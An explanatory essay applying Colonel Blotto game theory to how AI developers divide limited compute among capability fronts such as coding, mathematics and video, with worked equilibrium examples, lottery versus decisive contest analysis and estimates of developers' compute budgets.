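# Colonel Blotto and contests on several fronts between AI developers

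## AI developers as contestants on several fronts

A Colonel Blotto game is a contest in which rivals divide limited budgets among several smaller contests that take place at once. Economists and mathematicians have studied such games since 1921, mostly with war, elections and patents in mind. Companies that build AI models face a similar choice. A developer has a fixed number of chips in a given quarter, and a chip used all quarter to train a video model can't also be used to improve coding. The developer has to decide how many chips to use to make its models better at coding, mathematics, generating video or controlling robots, while its rivals are dividing their own chips.

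Developers take this choice seriously. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told taekim that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about allocating computing power between teams. A quarter is also a realistic unit of time, since Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its internal compute budget every quarter. Fortune also reported that a safety team received far less than the fifth of OpenAI's secured computing power that the company had publicly promised it.

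### The five parts of the model

The problem has five parts, all of which appear in the framework set out in Kovenock and Roberson's (2010) survey, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*. The *contestants* are the rivals, here AI developers, and most of the theory covers just two. Each has a *budget*, the limited resource it divides, which is mainly computing power but also includes staff and money. The *fronts*, called battlefields in the literature, are the simultaneous contests. For an AI developer, a front is a capability domain or the market that domain serves. If contestant $i$ has budget $B_i$ and puts $x_{i,j}$ on front $j$, then each $x_{i,j}$ must be at least zero and their sum across fronts cannot exceed $B_i$.

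The *contest success function* is the rule that turns the rivals' spending on a front into each one's chance of winning it. On a *decisive front* the higher spender wins for certain, however thin the margin. (The literature speaks of an auction contest success function, though in this auction the losing bidder pays as well.) On a *noisy front* spending buys only a chance of winning. In the lottery form, A's chance on front $j$ is its share of the total spending there:

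$$p_{A,j} = \frac{x_{A,j}}{x_{A,j} + x_{B,j}}$$

A developer that outspends its rival three to one on such a front wins it three times in four. Kovenock and Roberson use the decisive form to describe settings where luck plays little part. Competition is harsher in those settings because one extra chip can change who wins.

The last element is the *aggregation rule*, which turns results on individual fronts into overall success. Under *total aggregation*, success is the total value of the fronts won. Other rules require a contestant to win a minimum number of fronts, which may be a majority, all of them (a *weakest-link objective*), or at least one (a *best-shot objective*). Rivals can have different rules. In the survey's example of counterterrorism, the defender must protect every target, while the attacker needs only one success.

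A hypothetical example shows how much the last two parts matter. Developer A has 100,000 chips and puts 50,000 on coding, 30,000 on mathematics and 20,000 on video. Developer B has 60,000 and puts 20,000 on coding, 40,000 on mathematics and none on video. If the fronts are decisive, B wins only mathematics. If they are lotteries, B's chances of winning are 29% in coding, 57% in mathematics and zero in video.

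| What B needs | B's result on decisive fronts | B's result on lottery fronts |
|---|---|---|
| As many fronts as possible | 1 front | 0.86 fronts on average |
| A majority (two of three) | Fails | Succeeds 16% of the time |
| Every front | Fails | Fails |
| Any one front | Succeeds | Succeeds 69% of the time |

The allocations are the same in every cell. Whether B's split is good or bad depends on how noisy the fronts are and what B is trying to achieve.

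### Equilibrium, and why a fixed plan can lose

A *pure strategy* is one fixed allocation. A *mixed strategy* chooses an allocation at random, with set probabilities, so that a rival cannot predict it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each contestant, in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own strategy.

The classic Blotto game has decisive fronts and total aggregation, and its contestants agree on the value of each front. The game is therefore *constant-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In a constant-sum game with two players, a contestant's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and its equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least that payoff whatever the rival does. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces this property to John von Neumann's minimax theorem.

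In most Blotto games with decisive fronts, no pure strategy can offer such a guarantee. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti, 2020) explains why this is so when rivals have equal budgets and there are more than two fronts of equal value. Suppose that two developers have 90 units each, and that one commits 30 to each of three fronts. The other can abandon one front, split the 30 units it saves between the other two, and win both by 45 to 30. But 0, 45 and 45 loses in turn to 1, 46 and 43, which wins the first two fronts. Every fixed split can be beaten in this way, so the equilibrium has to be in mixed strategies. One exception is a contestant whose budget is at least its rival's multiplied by the number of fronts. It can match the rival's whole budget on every front at once, so it has no need to hide its plan. Contestants also have no need to be unpredictable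 on lottery fronts under total aggregation, because a small change in spending makes only a small change in the odds.

The constant-sum assumption is strong for AI developers, because a company that sells mainly to programmers and a company that owns a video platform probably value a lead in video differently. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, let the rivals value fronts differently and found ranges of cases with several equilibria that give the contestants different payoffs. In those cases, knowing the budgets and the values is not enough to predict the outcome.

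### When each front can be analysed alone

It is tempting to assume that rivalry on several fronts always calls for one grand strategy. Often it doesn't. The opening lemma of Kovenock and Roberson's survey gives conditions under which the fronts come apart completely. Suppose that the values of the fronts won simply add up, and that the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each front. Then A's expected payoff is

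$$\sum_{j} \left[\, w_j \, p_{A,j}(x_{A,j}, x_{B,j}) - c_j(x_{A,j}) \,\right]$$

where $w_j$ is the value of front $j$ to A and $c_j$ is the cost of spending there. Each bracket contains the spending on one front and nothing from any other. To make the sum as large as possible, A can therefore make each bracket as large as possible by itself, and the rivalry reduces to $n$ unconnected contests. What a rival does in video gives no reason to change anything in coding.

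The result assumes that contestants care only about expected payoffs and that luck on one front is independent of luck on the others. Under those assumptions, fronts affect one another only if their costs are not separate or their values do not simply add up. Costs are linked mainly by a shared budget. Once the budget is fully allocated, another chip for video has to come from coding or mathematics, and the developer gives up what the chip would have contributed there. Technology that strengthens every front also links the costs. A non-additive aggregation rule links the benefits. For example, a developer that needs two fronts out of three and is certain of coding and mathematics gains nothing by winning video.

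Whether this applies to AI developers has to be inferred, and the answer depends on the time span. If a developer could rent any number of chips at a going price, each team's chips would be a separate cost, and under total aggregation the lemma would apply. The coding team would rent chips until another one would cost more than it earned, regardless of how many the video team rented. Over several years that may be a fair approximation, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power and keep signing contracts for more. It is a poor approximation within a single quarter, because teams compete for the same chips when computing power is scarce. Brockman told taekim that OpenAI has lived with such scarcity for many years.

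The classic game also assumes that an unspent budget is worthless, but chips have other uses, such as being rented out. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, now makes more than half its money from renting out compute, while Elon Musk sidelines internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine. Kovenock and Roberson account for other uses by giving each unspent unit a value. If budgets are small relative to the prizes, both sides still spend everything and the classic solution still applies, but if budgets are large enough, one or both hold something back.

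### How unequal the budgets are

The theory depends heavily on the *budget ratio*, the weaker contestant's budget divided by the stronger one's. The best public figures for AI developers are in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which the research group Epoch AI published in September 2026. The figures are for December 2025 and are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the peak speed of a mixed fleet of chips in 8-bit arithmetic. The table's last column divides each median by OpenAI's.

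| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Ratio to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 0.68 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 0.57 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.35 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more computing power. Even if SpaceXAI's true figure was at the top of its range and OpenAI's was at the bottom, SpaceXAI had little more than half of OpenAI's computing power. The list covers only American companies, so it omits the leading Chinese developers. It is also a year old, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years.

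These figures include the chips that serve customers as well as those used for research and training, and the mix differs between companies. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half and half. Anthropic leans further towards research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most going to research and development and an estimated share of less than a third to serving customers. As a rough calculation, if two thirds of Anthropic's chips and half of OpenAI's were doing research at the end of 2025, counting only those chips would raise Anthropic's budget ratio from 0.68 to about 0.9. The right ratio depends on how a front is defined, since research chips are the budget in a race to build the best coding model, while competition for coding customers also draws on the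 chips that answer their requests.

Other measures give a lower ratio. The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes the possible bias and adds that Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, or growth that came late in the year, could explain the gap. Still, the budget ratio ranges from 0.42 to 0.9 depending on the measure, which makes it an unreliable input for a theory that depends on it.

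Developers cannot move some of the computing power between fronts, so that part is not a budget in the Blotto sense. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to switch those machines to research. Including or excluding them could change the estimates for the two companies by 10 to 25%. For Google and Meta, it is difficult to separate the AI lab's chips from those of the parent company. The table gives each contestant's total computing power but not how it is divided among coding, video and other uses.

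### Where the theory came from

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921 but gave no general solution. Boix-Adserà and colleagues credit his paper as the first in game theory to set out the ideas of pure and mixed strategies. In 1938 Borel and Jean Ville solved the case of equal budgets and three equally valuable fronts. *Colonel Richard's Game* (Grometstein and Shoham, 1989) traces Colonel Blotto to a 1933 collection by the English puzzle-setter H. Phillips, in which Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses held by three enemy units. The statistician John Tukey brought the name into an academic journal in 1949.

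In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a memorandum for the US Air Force's Project RAND, Blotto and an enemy attack a set of hills of different values. The solution for three hills and equal forces shows what a mixed strategy can look like. Blotto draws a triangle whose side lengths match the hills' values, inscribes a circle in it and raises a hemisphere on the circle. He picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface and drops it straight down into the triangle. Lines from that point to the corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, and he divides his forces in proportion to their areas. If one hill is worth more than the other two together, no such triangle exists, and he sends everything to that hill.

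Gross and Wagner also solved the game for two fronts and any pair of budgets. According to Paarporn and Marden, that remained the state of the art for over fifty years. In 2006 the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more equal fronts. Much new work followed, and it continues. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) proves that even with two fronts, finding an approximate equilibrium can be as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game if the payoff on each front rises in steps. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (November 2026) presents an algorithm that builds a near-optimal mixed strategy from a list of candidate allocations.

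Theorists listed research and development as an application of contests on several fronts well before the current competition between AI developers. Kovenock and Roberson's 2010 survey opens with product innovation, where a company may need a collection of related patents, and their 2015 paper names research and development competition as an application. Boix-Adserà and colleagues come closest to the AI case. They describe companies dividing fixed research budgets among potential drugs, and companies dividing resources among new local markets, each of which tends to go to the biggest spender. None of these works discusses AI developers, so treating coding or video as a front extends their examples. The drug example is easier to defend than the coding one because the first company to develop a drug gets the patent and all the profits, whereas the developer of the best coding model gets no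 patent on the whole coding market.

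## Dividing a budget when every front won adds to the total

Suppose that two developers play the classic Colonel Blotto game, in which whoever commits more to a front wins it. One has 100 units of computing power and the other has 60. They compete on five fronts that both value equally: coding, mathematics, video, robotics and voice. Their budget ratio of 0.6 is between Meta's ratio to OpenAI and Anthropic's ratio to OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025.

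### Why a fixed division loses

With equal budgets and three fronts, the reply that beat an even split of 90 works against any fixed division. The developer spends nothing on the front where the rival spends most. On each of the other two, it matches the rival and adds half of the rival's largest amount. If the rival spends $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$, the reply is $x_1 + x_3/2$, $x_2 + x_3/2$ and $0$. This uses the same total as the rival's plan and wins two of the three fronts.

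A larger budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the stronger developer divides 100 units over three fronts in a fixed way, at least one front gets no more than 33.3, and the weaker developer, with 60 units, can win that one. On five fronts, the three that the stronger developer funds least hold at most 60 units together. If the division is uneven, they hold less than 60, and the weaker developer can win all three. The best fixed plan is an even split of 20 units per front, which still loses two fronts to a rival that knows about it. A fixed plan is even worse for the weaker developer, because a rival with 100 units that knows how the 60 are divided can outspend it on every front.

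Both sides therefore want to be unpredictable. Gross and Wagner solved the game with two fronts, which is the easiest case to follow. In one solution for budgets of 100 and 60, the stronger side puts 30 on one front and 70 on the other, tossing a coin to decide which front gets which. The weaker side tosses its own coin and puts all 60 on one front. Half the time that 60 meets the 30 and wins, so the weaker side wins half a front on average, out of two. It can't do better, because being able to win a front whichever way the stronger side's coin lands would take more than 30 on each front, which exceeds its budget. The stronger side can't do better either, because beating 60 on both fronts would take more than 120.

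### The solution for three or more fronts

With more fronts, a coin toss is no longer enough. For equal budgets, Gross and Wagner extended Borel and Ville's solution from three equal fronts to any number, using the same hemisphere. A regular polygon with one side for each front replaces the triangle, and Blotto divides his budget in proportion to the random point's distances from the sides. A property of spheres makes each distance equally likely to take any value between zero and the circle's diameter, so spending on each front is uniform between zero and twice an even share.

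Gross and Wagner found other solutions with the same property, including some made of ever smaller hexagons that they called snowflakes. They believed that every solution for three equal fronts and equal budgets had this property, but couldn't prove it. According to *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, Roberson's 2006 theorem confirms that they were right.

The same theorem covers unequal budgets. As Kovenock and Roberson state it in their survey, it applies to three or more equal fronts when the budget ratio is above $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of fronts. With five fronts the threshold is 0.4, so the example qualifies. On each front, the stronger side's spending is uniform between zero and twice its even share, which here means between 0 and 40. The weaker side spends nothing on a front with probability 0.4, which is one minus the budget ratio, and otherwise draws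 from the same range. Its expected share of the fronts is half the budget ratio:

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{B_B}{B_A} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{60}{100} = 0.3$$

This comes to 1.5 fronts out of five, and the stronger side expects the other 3.5.

*Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* includes a short proof that neither side can improve on this. The stronger side's spending on each front is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40. If the weaker side puts $x$ on a front, it wins that front with probability $x/40$ for $x$ up to 40, and spending more adds nothing. Each unit therefore adds at most 1/40 to the expected number of fronts won, so 60 units win at most 1.5 fronts on average.

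The stronger side's rival stays away from each front with probability 0.4, so any positive amount $x$ up to 40 wins a front with probability $0.4 + 0.6x/40$. The rival's absences are worth $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ fronts, and each of the stronger side's 100 units adds at most 0.015 of a front, or 1.5 fronts in all. The stronger side can therefore expect to win at most 3.5 fronts. The weaker side's ceiling is 1.5, and the two ceilings add up to all five fronts, so neither side can gain by changing its plan. The same argument works for other budgets. Each of the weaker side's units adds $n/(2B_A)$ of a front, so its whole budget wins $nB_B/(2B_A)$ fronts. Dividing by $n$ gives its share of the fronts, which is half the budget ratio.

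The side with fewer units does better by leaving some fronts empty. Suppose it instead chose its units for every front uniformly at random between 0 and 24, which averages 12 per front and uses up its 60. A rival that put 20 on each front would then win each with probability 20/24, and the weaker side would win about 0.83 fronts on average. If the weaker side leaves some fronts empty, it can put as many as 40 units on the others, and the stronger side can't guard all five fronts against 40.

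The proof also shows what extra computing power is worth. One more unit wins the weaker side 0.025 of a front on average, and the stronger side only 0.015. Kovenock and Roberson point out that both sides act as if they were bidding in a separate auction for each front, where losers also pay their bids. In the example, the prize in each auction would be worth 40 units to the weaker side and about 67 to the stronger. No money changes hands in the Blotto game, but using a unit on one front means giving up the chance to use it on another, and that lost chance works like a price.

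### Why each draw must respect the budget

So far the solution gives the odds for each front separately. Those odds determine the payoffs, but the amounts must also fit within the budget. If the stronger side drew five amounts between 0 and 40 independently, their total would average 100, but it would exceed 100 half the time and could come close to 200. A developer can't train models on chips it doesn't have, so its total can never exceed 100. It can't hold some chips back as a safety margin either, because a total that never exceeds 100 can average 100 only if it equals 100 every time. The developer therefore has to offset large amounts on some fronts with small amounts on others.

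The weaker side can do this by picking three of the five fronts at random and drawing a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 20. It then spends $t$, $20 + t$ and $40 - 2t$ on the three fronts, in random order. These amounts always add up to 60. The first is uniform between 0 and 20, the second between 20 and 40, and the third between 0 and 40, so spending on an active front is uniform between 0 and 40. Each front is active with probability three fifths, as the solution requires.

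The stronger side can do the same on three fronts, with a $t$ of its own, and this uses 60 of its units. On the other two it spends $u$ and $40 - u$, with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 40. A single play of the game might look like this:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Video | Robotics | Voice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side | 12 | 32 | 16 | 9 | 31 | 100 |
| Weaker side | 25 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
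| Winner | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger | |

The weaker side is lucky here and wins two fronts. It uses a *guerrilla strategy*, leaving randomly chosen fronts empty so that it can put more of its budget on the others. This differs from specialising in, say, coding and robotics, because the empty fronts change from one draw to the next. The stronger side uses *complete coverage*, putting some of its budget on every front.

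Finding random allocations that always add up to the budget is hard in general, so theorists often require them to do so only on average. In this variant, called the General Lotto game, the weaker side's share is half the budget ratio for any number of fronts. Paarporn and Marden consider it an accurate approximation to the Blotto game with ten fronts or more. In the example, with five fronts and a budget ratio of 0.6, the two games give the same payoffs.

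Chips also come in whole units, which changes the mathematics. Sergiu Hart solved the whole-unit game in 2008 for equal budgets and for some unequal ones, as *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) recounts. Dziubiński's *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) solved further unequal cases, including 100 whole units against 60 on five fronts. Rounding can matter even when the units are small. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* describes a two-front game in which both sides may spend only multiples of some small amount. However small that amount is, the game has an equilibrium in which one side could gain a twelfth of the total value if it were allowed to spend an amount between the permitted steps, because a tiny increase would turn a tie into a win.

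A company is unlikely to allocate its compute at random, but it can still keep its rival from predicting the allocation, which is what matters. Ewerhart and Kovenock study a Blotto game in which each player privately knows how much it values each front. They find that, with enough fronts, there is an equilibrium in which each player spends more on a front the more it values that front. Rivals that don't know a player's priorities can't predict where its budget will go. For AI developers, this seems a more natural reading of a mixed strategy than deliberate randomization. It also suggests that keeping commercial priorities secret has some competitive value.

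### When the weaker budget falls below the threshold

The half-ratio formula holds only when the budget ratio is above $2/n$. In the example, the weaker side is active on fewer fronts at a time as its budget shrinks, averaging three with 60 units and two with 40. At 40 units, its whole budget equals the top of the stronger side's range, so with any less it can't reach the top even by putting everything on one front. Kovenock and Roberson's 2015 paper describes this as the point where the weaker side can't shrink its set of active fronts any further. With a smaller budget, its payoff is less than half the ratio.

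Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, corrected the boundaries given in the 2006 article. The formula holds for ratios strictly above $2/n$, and a second solution holds from $1/(n-1)$ up to and including $2/n$. With five fronts, the second solution covers ratios from 0.25 to 0.4. Here the weaker side's expected share is

$$\frac{2}{n} - \frac{2B_A}{n^2 B_B}$$

Suppose the weaker developer has 30 units instead of 60. It picks two fronts at random and splits the 30 between them at a random point. On each front, the stronger side spends exactly 30 with probability one third, matching its rival's entire budget, and otherwise spends a uniformly random amount between 0 and 30. The weaker side expects to win 0.67 of a front, whereas the half-ratio formula gives 0.75. Roberson also withdrew the claim that the stronger side's spending probabilities on each front are unique in this range, but the payoffs were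 correct.

The result for the lower range also shows how much randomising helps the stronger side on three fronts. With budgets of 100 and 60, the ratio of the weaker side's budget to the stronger side's is below the threshold of two thirds. The weaker side can then expect to win about 0.89 of a front if its rival randomises properly, whereas it could win at least one against any fixed plan.

When the weaker side's budget is less than $1/(n-1)$ of the stronger side's, its payoff changes in steps as the ratio falls. The payoff reaches zero at a ratio of $1/n$, where the stronger side no longer needs to hide its plan.

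These thresholds depend on the number of fronts, which is partly a matter of definition. An analyst could count coding as one front, or count web development, security and scientific software separately. Epoch AI's median estimates give SpaceXAI a ratio of 0.35 to OpenAI, which is below the threshold for five equal fronts (0.4) but above the threshold for six (0.33). The count matters less for Anthropic, whose ratio of 0.68 exceeds the threshold whenever there are at least three fronts, though only barely with exactly three. Once a developer's ratio is above the threshold, counting more fronts does not change its expected share.

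### Fronts of unequal value

Fronts such as coding and voice are unlikely to be worth the same, and a game with a few large fronts is harder to solve than one with many small ones. If both sides agree on what each front is worth, the simple solution still works as long as no front's share of the total value exceeds half the budget ratio. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* gives a fast way to draw exact equilibrium allocations under this condition.

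In the example, the limit on one front's share of the total value is 30%. If coding holds exactly 30%, the stronger side's spending on it is uniform between 0 and 60, which is twice coding's share of 100 units. The weaker side still spends nothing on coding with probability 0.4, and otherwise draws its spending from the same range. It still expects 30% of the total value. If coding held 35%, the range would run to 70, which is more than the weaker side owns. The two sides would then need different odds, and no simple formula gives them. When budgets are equal, the range stays within each side's budget as long as no front holds more than half the total value. Thomas studied unequal values with equal budgets in 2018.

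Rivals may also disagree about what the fronts are worth. Kovenock and Roberson analyze this case in a 2015 paper that was published in a journal in 2021. The roles switch on fronts where the weaker side's valuation, relative to the stronger side's, is above a certain cut-off. The side with the smaller total budget always spends something on these fronts, and the side with the larger budget sometimes spends nothing. This suggests that a smaller developer that earns most of its money from programmers could be the more dependable spender on coding, even though its rival has more chips. More than one cut-off can balance both budgets, which is why Kovenock and Roberson found several equilibria in such games.

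### Lottery fronts and Friedman's rule

On decisive fronts, spending one unit less than the rival is as bad as spending nothing. Advertising doesn't work like that, and the best-known result for noisy fronts comes from advertising. In *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures* (1958), Friedman, who worked for M&M's Candies, analysed how a company should divide its advertising money among areas and media.

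Friedman's rule, as Kovenock and Roberson state it, applies to lottery fronts whose values both sides agree on. Each side divides its budget in proportion to the values of the fronts, and neither randomises. In the example, the stronger developer puts 20 on every front and the weaker one puts 12. The weaker developer wins each front with probability $12/32$, or 37.5%, and so wins 1.875 of the five fronts on average.

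The rule works because of diminishing returns. If front $j$ has value $v_j$, one more unit from the weaker side raises its expected payoff at the rate

$$\frac{v_j\,x_{A,j}}{(x_{A,j}+x_{B,j})^2}$$

which falls as $x_{B,j}$ rises. When both sides spend in proportion to value, this rate is the same on every front. In the example it is about 0.02 of a front per unit. A unit moved from video to coding would leave a front where it earned that rate and arrive at one where it earns slightly less. Large moves lose more. If the weaker side left two fronts empty and put 20 on each of the others, it would have an even chance on three fronts and expect only 1.5. Since no move helps, either side could publish its plan without losing anything.

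Fronts that differ in value are easy to handle here. If coding holds 40% of the total value, it gets 40 of the stronger side's units and 24 of the weaker side's, and the weaker side's chance of winning it is still 37.5%. Rivals who value the same front differently are also easier to handle than in the original game. In *The lottery Blotto game*, Osório (2013) computed every pure equilibrium of the game with lottery fronts for any valuations, which he notes isn't possible for the original game.

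### Why noise helps the weaker side

On lottery fronts the weaker side's expected share equals its share of the combined budget, which is 60 out of 160. On decisive fronts it gets half the budget ratio, and half the ratio is always smaller unless the budgets are equal. If $b$ is the budget ratio, the two shares are

$$\frac{b}{1+b} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{b}{2}$$

and the first is larger whenever $b$ is below one. The table gives the expected number of fronts won out of five when the stronger side has 100 units.

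| Weaker side's budget | Decisive fronts | Lottery fronts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 80 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| 60 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.83 |

The gap arises because the stronger side can guarantee a win on a decisive front by slightly outspending its rival, but can't guarantee one on a lottery front however much it spends. Doubling its spending on a lottery front from 20 to 40 units against a rival's 12 raises its chance of winning from 62.5% to only 77%. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, while the weaker side's few units still give it a real chance of winning.

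Switching from decisive to lottery fronts helps a developer with 60 units as much as raising its budget to 75 units would on decisive fronts. A developer with 20 units goes from having no chance to winning a sixth of the fronts on average. The table counts only expected totals, so it doesn't show whether the weaker side can win a contest that requires a certain number of fronts.

### The Tullock exponent

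Real fronts can lie anywhere between a lottery and an auction, or be noisier than a lottery. Economists describe the whole range with a formula that first appeared in research on rent-seeking, the effort that people spend on winning favours such as licences or subsidies. It is named after the economist Gordon Tullock and has an exponent $r$:

$$p_{A,j} = \frac{x_{A,j}^{\,r}}{x_{A,j}^{\,r} + x_{B,j}^{\,r}}$$

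At $r = 0$ spending makes no difference and each side wins half the time. At $r = 1$ the formula is the lottery. As $r$ grows without limit, the front becomes decisive. The weaker side's chance on a front where it spends 12 against 20 falls quickly as the exponent rises:

| Exponent $r$ | Chance of winning with 12 against 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 7% |
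| 10 | 0.6% |

The exponent also affects how the sides should divide their budgets. At any positive exponent up to one, returns diminish from the first unit, so spending in proportion to value remains an equilibrium, and the weaker side in the example expects to win 2.18 fronts at $r = 0.5$. Above one, the first few units on a front add very little, and proportional spending may no longer be an equilibrium. At $r = 2$, the weaker side expects to win 1.32 fronts if it puts 12 on each of the five, but 1.5 if it puts 20 on each of three and nothing on the others, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Games like this may have no pure equilibrium, and randomising becomes useful again well before the fronts are fully decisive.

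Kovenock and Roberson's survey cites 2005 work by the economist Alex Robson on another contest success function, under which one or both contestants may drop out of some fronts even though the fronts are noisy. They do so openly and always from the same fronts, unlike a guerrilla that hides which fronts it has left empty.

### What makes an AI front decisive or noisy

The theory doesn't supply an exponent for coding or video, so placing an AI front on this scale requires inference. Computing power first has to produce a better model, and the better model then has to attract customers. For someone allocating chips, a front is decisive only if both steps are reliable, and luck in either one makes it noisy.

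Easy switching makes the second step more reliable. Companies that use a model through an API can often change supplier by editing a few lines of code, so a small lead in quality can quickly win a lot of business. Public rankings have a similar effect, because they put one model first even when its lead is tiny. If every customer bought the model at the top of the same ranking, the second step would be close to an auction.

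Customers' tastes differ, though. Some programmers want fast answers while others want careful ones, and some film studios want photographic realism while others want cartoons. The developer that spends more therefore gets more customers, but not all of them. The lottery formula then gives a market share instead of a chance of winning, which is the interpretation Paarporn and Marden recommend for market competition. The expected total is the same either way, since a guaranteed 37.5% of a market is worth the same on average as a 37.5% chance of all of it.

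The first step depends on research luck. Two teams with the same number of chips can finish a quarter with models of very different quality because one found a better training method. Luck matters less where results follow predictably from computing power than where progress depends on a new idea. It should therefore matter more in a young field such as robotics than in an established one where developers mostly scale up methods they all know. This is a plausible guess, but it could be wrong for any particular front.

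The length of the contest also matters. If a developer has a 37.5% chance of leading after each new round of models, independently of earlier rounds, its chance of leading after at least five of nine rounds is only about 22%. If winning a front means being ahead most of the time over several years, luck partly averages out, and the front is more decisive than any single release.

A head start and noise can both protect a developer that spends less, but they work differently. Paarporn and Marden mention established companies whose loyal customers a newcomer has to win over. They model this advantage by adding a fixed bonus to one side's spending before comparing the two. With a bonus of 10 on a decisive front, a developer that spends 12 is treated as spending 22, so it beats a rival that spends 20 and loses to one that spends 23. The bonus changes how much the rival must spend to win, but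 the front remains just as decisive. A company's existing customers in coding may therefore be weak evidence of how much luck there is in coding research.

The weaker side can lose fronts by misjudging how noisy they are, and how many it loses depends on the mistake. Suppose that all five fronts are lotteries and the stronger side puts 20 on each, but the weaker side follows its guerrilla strategy. It then expects to win about 1.35 fronts instead of 1.875. Now suppose that the fronts are decisive and the weaker side puts 12 on each. This does no harm while the stronger side keeps randomising, because each unit still adds a fortieth of a front to the weaker side's expected total, wherever it goes. But if the stronger side finds out, it can win all five fronts with little more than 60 of its 100 units.

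## When a weaker contestant gains by concentrating

In *Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions*, Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues (2014) advise a weaker player that wants to win occasionally to give up some fronts and put its resources into the others. This advice is sound on decisive fronts under total aggregation, as long as the weaker side keeps changing which fronts it gives up. In the example of 100 units against 60, a weaker developer that permanently drops video and robotics usually does worse than one that competes everywhere.

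### The guerrilla result

In that example, the weaker developer leaves each front empty with probability 0.4 and otherwise chooses how much to commit with the same probabilities as the stronger one. It therefore wins, on average, half of the fronts it fights, or 1.5 out of three.

Under the guerrilla strategy, the weaker contestant leaves each front empty with a probability of one minus the ratio of its budget to its rival's, so the degree of concentration depends on that ratio. Estimates of Anthropic's budget relative to OpenAI's range from 0.42 to 0.9. At 0.9, Anthropic would leave a tenth of the fronts empty at any one time and would hardly be concentrating, while at 0.42 it would leave more than half of them empty.

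The guerrilla strategy doesn't win more fronts than other plans against a rival that already randomises correctly. Twelve units on each of five fronts, 20 on each of three and 30 on each of two all win 1.5 fronts on average. But a rival that learns of a fixed plan can win every front, whereas one that learns the guerrilla's odds still doesn't know which fronts will be empty this time. *Distribution of Resources in a Competitive Environment*, an earlier discussion paper by Avrahami and Kareev, says the weaker side must vary its effort from one occasion to the next.

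### Specialising in public

A company can keep its internal allocation secret, but it can't easily hide that it has no video product. Suppose that the fronts are decisive and the stronger developer knows which fronts its rival contests, though not how much it spends on each. If the weaker developer contests only coding, mathematics and video, the stronger one wins robotics and voice with token amounts and spends nearly all of its 100 units on the other three. This leaves a game with three fronts, in which the weaker developer wins 0.89 fronts on average.

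By the same reasoning, the weaker developer expects to win 1.2 fronts if it openly contests four, 0.5 if it contests two, and none if it contests one. If it might contest any of the five, it expects to win 1.5. Each front it publicly abandons lowers the number it expects to win by at least 0.3. The guerrilla strategy also leaves two fronts empty on average, but these help the weaker developer because the rival still has to defend them, whereas it can ignore a front that has been publicly abandoned.

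If the rival can also see the amounts, the weaker developer wins nothing. *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) proves the related result that, with two players, the weaker one never gains by publicly committing resources to a front in advance, however valuable the front is.

On lottery fronts, concentrating lowers the number of fronts the weaker developer can expect to win, even if its rival doesn't respond. If the weaker developer puts 30 units on each of two fronts while its rival keeps 20 on each of all five, it wins each of the two with probability 60% and expects to win 1.2 fronts. Spreading the same 60 units evenly over all five would raise that to 1.875, because returns on a lottery front diminish from the first unit.

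The weaker developer does even worse if the stronger one responds by leaving token amounts on the three empty fronts and putting 50 on each of the other two. Its chance of winning each of those two falls back to 30 in 80, or 37.5%, so it wins 0.75 of a front on average.

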